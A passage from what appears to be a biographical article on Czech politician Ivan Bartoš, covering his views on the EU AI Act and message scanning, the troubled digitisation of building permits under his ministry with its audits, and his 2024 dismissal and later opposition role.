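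The 2024 Act kept the second test for high-risk systems, the ban on private social scoring and the national-security exemption, but replaced the list of techniques with a broader definition and set direct duties for general-purpose models. The 2026 amendments mainly extended deadlines. Agence Europe's *EU27 refines position in third draft proposal on revision of AI Act* describes a Council draft that postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. The final deal also gave states until August 2027 to set up test environments, according to EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce.

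### His views on AI and privacy

Bartoš's statements on AI were close to the position he had negotiated. In March 2024, when Parliament approved the Act, he said that keeping up with technology meant knowing both its opportunities and its risks. In Digitální Česko's *Europoslanci schválili nová pravidla pro umělou inteligenci* (2024), he also credited the Czech presidency with winning unanimous support among governments and playing an important role in the later talks with Parliament. The first claim is sound, but the second is harder to support because those talks took place in 2023, when Sweden and then Spain held the presidency.

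He set out his views more fully in a statement carried by the Czech news agency CTK on 1 August 2024, when the Act came into force. He said he wanted AI to be ethical and transparent, with protection for citizens' rights and room for Czech companies to lead. He argued that the Act was not regulation in the traditional sense, because it focused on misuse and high-risk systems, with stricter rules for higher risks.

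He also promoted "sandboxes", controlled environments where firms can test AI before selling it. He thought they would lower start-up costs and make companies more competitive, and that several countries could share one. He said the EU was "setting a global standard". In December 2022 the ministers had said only that the law could set one, according to the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 6 December 2022* (2022).

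He was much less diplomatic about private communication. In 2022 the Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to search for child sexual abuse material. Bartoš called this a "completely inadmissible obligation to sneak in all (!) private e-mails and chats", as quoted by POLITICO. "All" was an exaggeration, since a court or independent authority would first have had to order the scanning of a particular service. But an order could then have covered people not suspected of anything, which was his main objection.

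His party has proposed a constitutional amendment that would allow the state to read private messages only with a reasoned court decision. The party acknowledges in its explanatory notes that criminal procedure already requires this, so the amendment would mainly make the requirement harder for a later parliament to remove.

Bartoš's August 2024 statement is his latest known public comment on AI. He has no public comment on record about catastrophic risk or loss of human control over AI systems.

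## The building-permit system, his dismissal and his return to opposition, 2022 to 2026

When Bartoš welcomed the AI Act on 1 August 2024, his ministry's new building-permit system had been running for a month. Architects, engineers and town officials were already complaining about it. At the end of September Fiala dismissed him, giving the state of the system as his main reason.

### One set of plans for every office

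Anyone who wants to build a house in the Czech Republic needs a permit from a building office, which must take account of the opinions of other authorities, such as the fire service. Under the old rules, applicants supplied several printed copies of the plans or took them to one authority after another. Each building office bought its own software.

The new system was meant to give all of them the same set of plans. An architect uploads the plans once, through a portal. The other authorities enter their opinions, and an official at the building office runs the case and issues the decision. The law eventually named six systems, which the ministry built as four: a portal for builders, a case system for officials, a document store and an online map of spatial plans. The main goal was to speed up permits. In its recovery plan, under which the EU pays for reforms once a country has carried them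 out, the Czech government promised to shorten the process by at least two years.

### A late start

The Chamber approved the project in December 2019 with 185 votes, and it became law as Act No. 47/2020. The Ministry of Regional Development (MMR), then under Klára Dostálová of ANO, commissioned two feasibility studies from the consultancy Deloitte. In the second, from December 2020, Deloitte estimated that a central case system would take at least four years, according to *Auditní zpráva ke stavu přípravy digitalizace stavebního řízení v České republice* (2025), a legal audit by the law firms PORTOS and MT Legal. That meant December 2024 at the earliest, five months after the eventual launch. Deloitte also advised the ministry to wait until parliament had passed a new Building Act, which it did in July 2021. The law firms concluded that the project was late before work on the case system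 had begun.

Dostálová's ministry opened four tenders on 8 October 2021, the first day of the election that removed her party from power. The ministry could not yet write a full specification, so it used a procedure that let it work out the details with the bidders. It expected to launch the systems in mid-2023. None of the four tenders covered the officials' case system, which the new Building Act had added that summer.

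Bartoš therefore inherited a short deadline and tenders that left out the most complicated part. The tenders were lawful, according to the law firms, and he could have continued with them.

### The redesign of 2022

In February 2022 the ministry decided to delay the case system until it had settled its own amendment to the Building Act. In April it stopped all work on the tenders. Staff left and the working groups broke up, according to a statement the law firms received in 2025, and for two months the department in charge had no head. In June parliament gave the ministry another year by postponing the Building Act from July 2023 to July 2024.

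An internal proposal from that summer argued for starting again. It said the planned systems would not work together, duplicated one another's functions and cost too much, and that many necessary tools were missing. The old design was meant to connect the many programs that local offices used, and nobody had revised it when the law added a central case system. The state's chief IT architect approved a simpler design in November 2022. The ministry put the cost of building and running the systems at 642 million crowns.

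PORTOS and MT Legal could not tell whether the redesign was necessary and left the question to technical experts. Deepview, which wrote the technical audit *Zpráva o technickém stavu informačních systémů sloužících k digitalizaci stavebního řízení* (MMR, 2025), judged the redesign justified and correct. This finding counts strongly in Bartoš's favour, because Deepview otherwise holds his ministry mainly responsible for the failure.

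The timing is much harder to defend. The ministry had been considering a redesign since January 2022, so the law firms thought it should have started preparing a new tender as soon as it abandoned the old ones. On 24 March 2023, the ministry published the new tender for a single supplier of the whole system. That left 15 months to choose a supplier and build, test and introduce the system.

On 5 September 2023 the competition office (ÚOHS) cancelled the tender. It found that the ministry had set delivery times and pricing terms that made bidding unreasonably difficult, and had ignored suppliers who pointed this out. A court in Brno upheld the decision in October 2024, three days after Bartoš left office. The ministry had also cancelled three of the old tenders in January 2023, but bidders challenged two of the cancellations, and the ministry did not end those tenders properly until November.

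### Eight months to build it

The ministry now had ten months and no supplier. Its own assessment had ranked development by state-owned IT companies as the best option, and the law firms criticised it for not choosing this option. The ministry replied in *Klíčová zjištění legislativní části auditu DSŘ s připomínkami Ministerstva pro místní rozvoj*, a list of the main legal findings with its objections, that it had asked the state company NAKIT but that NAKIT did not have enough free capacity.

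On 2 November 2023 the ministry invited InQool, the company it had selected in the cancelled tender, to negotiate. They signed a contract the next day, without open competition. Czech law allows this in extreme urgency, but only if the buyer did not cause the urgency. The law firms found that the ministry had caused the urgency through its own decisions since 2022, and must have known that the contract was unlawful. The ministry called the claim that it must have known "unfounded speculation", but its published objections do not address the finding that the contract was unlawful. The competition office banned further work under the contract from 23 September 2024.

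For the builders' portal, the ministry paid a supplier for programmers by the day and told them what to build, so no contract described the finished portal. This method is legal and quick, but it requires a buyer who can manage software development, and the law firms found no sign that the ministry had a team of analysts. Earlier government reviewers thought the ministry could not hold the supplier liable for faults in the portal because it had bought only working time, but the law firms read the contract as giving a one-year guarantee, which the ministry did not use.

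The review, *Zpráva o stavu digitalizace stavebního řízení, včetně návrhu dalšího postupu*, gives these values for the main contracts, including VAT:

| Part of the system | How the ministry bought it | Million crowns |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' case system | Contract with InQool without open competition | 37.8 |
| Further work on the case system | Programmers' time | 23.9 |
| Builders' portal | Programmers' time, two contracts | 59.4 |
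| Map of spatial plans | The one 2021 tender that continued | 269.7 |

The map was the most expensive item partly because its price included hardware and five years of support. The portal and the case system, which caused most of the trouble, together cost about 121 million crowns. By the end of September 2024, suppliers had invoiced 332 million crowns for the whole project.

The ministry arranged the document store only on 19 April 2024, ten weeks before the launch, by adapting licences it already owned. The rules were also still changing. Parliament amended the Building Act five times during the preparations, and the decree on how the systems should operate came out on 26 June, five days before they went live. The suppliers could not have built for rules that did not yet exist, but the ministry was partly responsible for this problem too, because writing the decrees was its job.

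Actum, which supervised the technical work for the ministry, told the project's steering committee in March and April 2024 that the ministry's team was too small and its workload unsustainable. By 26 April, nine critical risks and five major problems remained unresolved. Deepview found that the ministry's leadership took no effective action, and concluded that it should have asked parliament for another postponement before the system went live on 1 July.

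### Half an hour becomes two

In the first three months, users sent the helpdesk more than 5,000 questions and error reports. Deepview found the case system practically unusable for everyday work at launch and still very hard to use in late September. The portal also started badly but gradually became usable.

In the October 2024 review, officials from four ministries described how this affected building offices. The first steps in a case, such as asking an applicant for missing documents, used to take about 30 minutes, but in the new system they took even the more experienced officials about two hours. The reviewers heard this at every office they visited.

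Many of the causes were simple. The case system did not import all the data applicants had entered in the portal, so officials had to retype some of it. To write a letter, they had to find the right template among several hundred, most meant for other authorities or other stages of a case. The document store kept each set of plans as one compressed file, so replacing a few drawings meant saving another copy of the whole set. Many officials went back to their old software to prepare documents, then moved the results into the new system.

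The reviewers blamed a lack of detailed requirements, which analysts normally draw up before programming starts by asking future users how they work. The ministry had analysed some administrative procedures but had gone almost straight to a technical specification. The system also had no automated tests, which rerun a standard set of checks after every change, so repairs broke functions that had worked the day before.

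The ministry had also failed to submit the system's operating documents to the Digital and Information Agency (DIA) or to get the agency's opinion before launch, although the law required both. This was especially awkward for Bartoš because the agency was created during his term.

The reviewers concluded that the system worked only in a formal sense and did not meet even the minimum requirements of the Building Act. For example, builders could not use the portal to request statements from the owners of roads and pipes, and people entitled to see a file could do so only on an official's computer. The data contained too many duplicates and unclear entries for reliable statistics, so the reviewers give no figure for delayed permits.

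They also warned that the EU could withhold up to 9.5 billion crowns of recovery money if the country missed a single target, the start of the new structure of building offices. The maximum would be that high only if the European Commission linked the target to the EU's specific recommendations for the country, and would otherwise be 3.2 billion. The ministry later said that the country would not lose the money set aside for the case system, because it had moved the money to other digital projects.

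The ministries of transport, finance, labour and health, which produced the review, were all held by Bartoš's political rivals in Fiala's SPOLU alliance. The government ordered the review on 25 September, the day after Fiala had decided to remove Bartoš. The reviewers had about three weeks and called their conclusions preliminary. The Ministry of Labour also commissioned both 2025 audits, but outside firms carried them out and largely confirmed the main criticisms. The technical auditors worked from contracts, program code and helpdesk records. They also supported the 2022 redesign, which suggests that they did not set out to condemn everything Bartoš had done.

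### What he could have done differently

Bartoš's side argued that he had taken over an unworkable design, and that a basic version could go live on time and be improved while in use. The contract with InQool reflects this plan, as it provided for a "necessary minimum" of systems to bridge the period until the full version was ready.

The first half of this defence is sound, since the law firms found that the project was already late before he took office and Deepview agreed that the design needed to change. The second half is weaker. Starting with a basic version can be sensible, but officials had to use this one, and it slowed their work. A trial in a few building offices would probably have revealed the slowdown within days.

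Postponement would also have caused problems. The case system was due by the third quarter of 2024 under the recovery plan, and a second delay to the Building Act would have embarrassed Bartoš, who had built his reputation on digitalisation. But the ministry had received Actum's warnings two to three months before the launch, so Deepview's criticism does not depend on hindsight.

It is less clear how far Bartoš was personally to blame. The published version of the legal audit blacks out the names of those who approved the main steps, and the law firms doubted that anyone could identify who was responsible beyond those who signed the final documents. They also treated any document that had not reached them by 10 March 2025 as non-existent, which may have made the project look more disorderly than it was. Deepview names the steering committee and the project managers as well as the ministry's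 leadership. As minister, Bartoš was politically responsible for all of them, but neither audit shows what he had read or heard before the launch.

### Twelve days in September

Pirate members re-elected Bartoš as chairman in January 2024, almost six months before the launch. In the European election in June, the party won 6% of the vote, down from 14% five years earlier, and kept one of its three seats. In the regional elections on 20 and 21 September, it kept only three of its 99 seats, according to *Czech Republic*, an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW. Bartoš resigned as chairman and did not run again. Zdeněk Hřib, the former mayor of Prague, succeeded him in November.

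Fiala refused to dismiss Bartoš on 12 September, but on 24 September, three days after the regional elections, he announced that he would. Bartoš left office on 30 September. In an online vote, 79% of the Pirates backed leaving the coalition, and the party's other two ministers submitted their resignations on 1 October. Fiala accepted the resignation of Michal Šalomoun, the minister for legislation. The foreign minister, Jan Lipavský, left the party and stayed in the government.

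Fiala attributed the dismissal to the delay in digitising building permits. The reviews and audits show that he had good grounds for dismissing the minister, but he had most of them by 12 September. Professional chambers had complained in July, and the association of towns and municipalities had sent a list of problems in August. However, the competition office's ban on work under the InQool contract took effect after that, on 23 September, and made repairs more difficult.

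OSW put more weight on electoral tactics. Fiala's Civic Democrats had done badly in the elections, his position in the party was weakening, and the next parliamentary election was a year away. The government's unpopular decisions had discouraged the party's voters. Removing the Pirates' leader was a way to win them back with fairly little political risk, because the government did not need the Pirates' four votes for its majority. Some Pirate politicians suspected pressure from businesses close to the Civic Democrats, but OSW reports this only as speculation.

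The two explanations are compatible. The system's failure gave Fiala a reason to dismiss Bartoš, and the election results probably explain why he did it that week.

The Pirates also objected to how Fiala dismissed Bartoš. The coalition agreement required the prime minister to seek the support of a minister's own party before dismissing that minister, and OSW concluded that Fiala broke this rule. The dismissal was still lawful, because under the constitution the president dismisses a minister when the prime minister proposes it. The agreement was a political promise, and with four deputies the Pirates could not enforce it. Members who had opposed joining the government in 2021 had warned of this weakness.

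### The system after Bartoš

The government chose to bypass the system partially rather than switch it off. Building offices could return to their old software, while builders kept using the portal. Deepview described this as largely a return to the situation before July 2024.

Deepview thought the ministry could keep and repair the portal and the case system but would have to redesign the document store. It considered the original suppliers the most efficient choice for finishing the work, if the law allowed it. The government reviewers had preferred a proper analysis followed by a new tender for everything except the map. They estimated this would take 32 to 38 months, so even with an immediate start it would have lasted until the second half of 2027. MMR's *Předběžná tržní konzultace* (2025) shows that the ministry was still asking suppliers that year for their views on a final version.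 The existing systems remained in use. MMR's undated notice *Plánované odstávky systémů stavební správy a územního plánování* warned users of interruptions while the ministry moved the data to a new data centre.

Any final version of the permit system will also have to fit a new structure of building offices. The original Building Act of 2021 would have moved these offices from municipalities and regions into a single state administration. Bartoš's 2023 amendment dropped that plan, but after the 2025 election, deputies from Babiš's new coalition proposed bringing it back. In a debate on 8 July 2026, Hřib defended Bartoš's version as the product of consensus and called the new one a botched job (Hřib, 2026, *Hřib (Piráti): Bartošova novela měla konsenzus, vaše je paskvil*). The new amendment became law in November. According to MMR (2026), it introduces the state administration in stages from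 1 December 2026, with a new network of regional offices from January 2028.

### Back in opposition

Bartoš kept his seat in the Chamber after his dismissal and won another term in October 2025, when the Pirates' list took 18 seats. Babiš became prime minister again in December, and the Pirates stayed in opposition. In the new Chamber, Bartoš took a seat on the Defence Committee and turned to defence and cybersecurity.

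He has also continued to speak on his former ministry's subjects. In *Bartoš (Piráti): Paní ministryně má sama máslo na hlavě* (2026), a speech of 2 July, he questioned Prime Minister Babiš about affordable housing. The Czech idiom in the headline suggests that the minister was herself partly to blame. He also commented on the NATO summit in Ankara on Facebook, under the headline *Bartoš (Piráti): Babiš couvá a kličkuje* ("Babiš is backing down and dodging").
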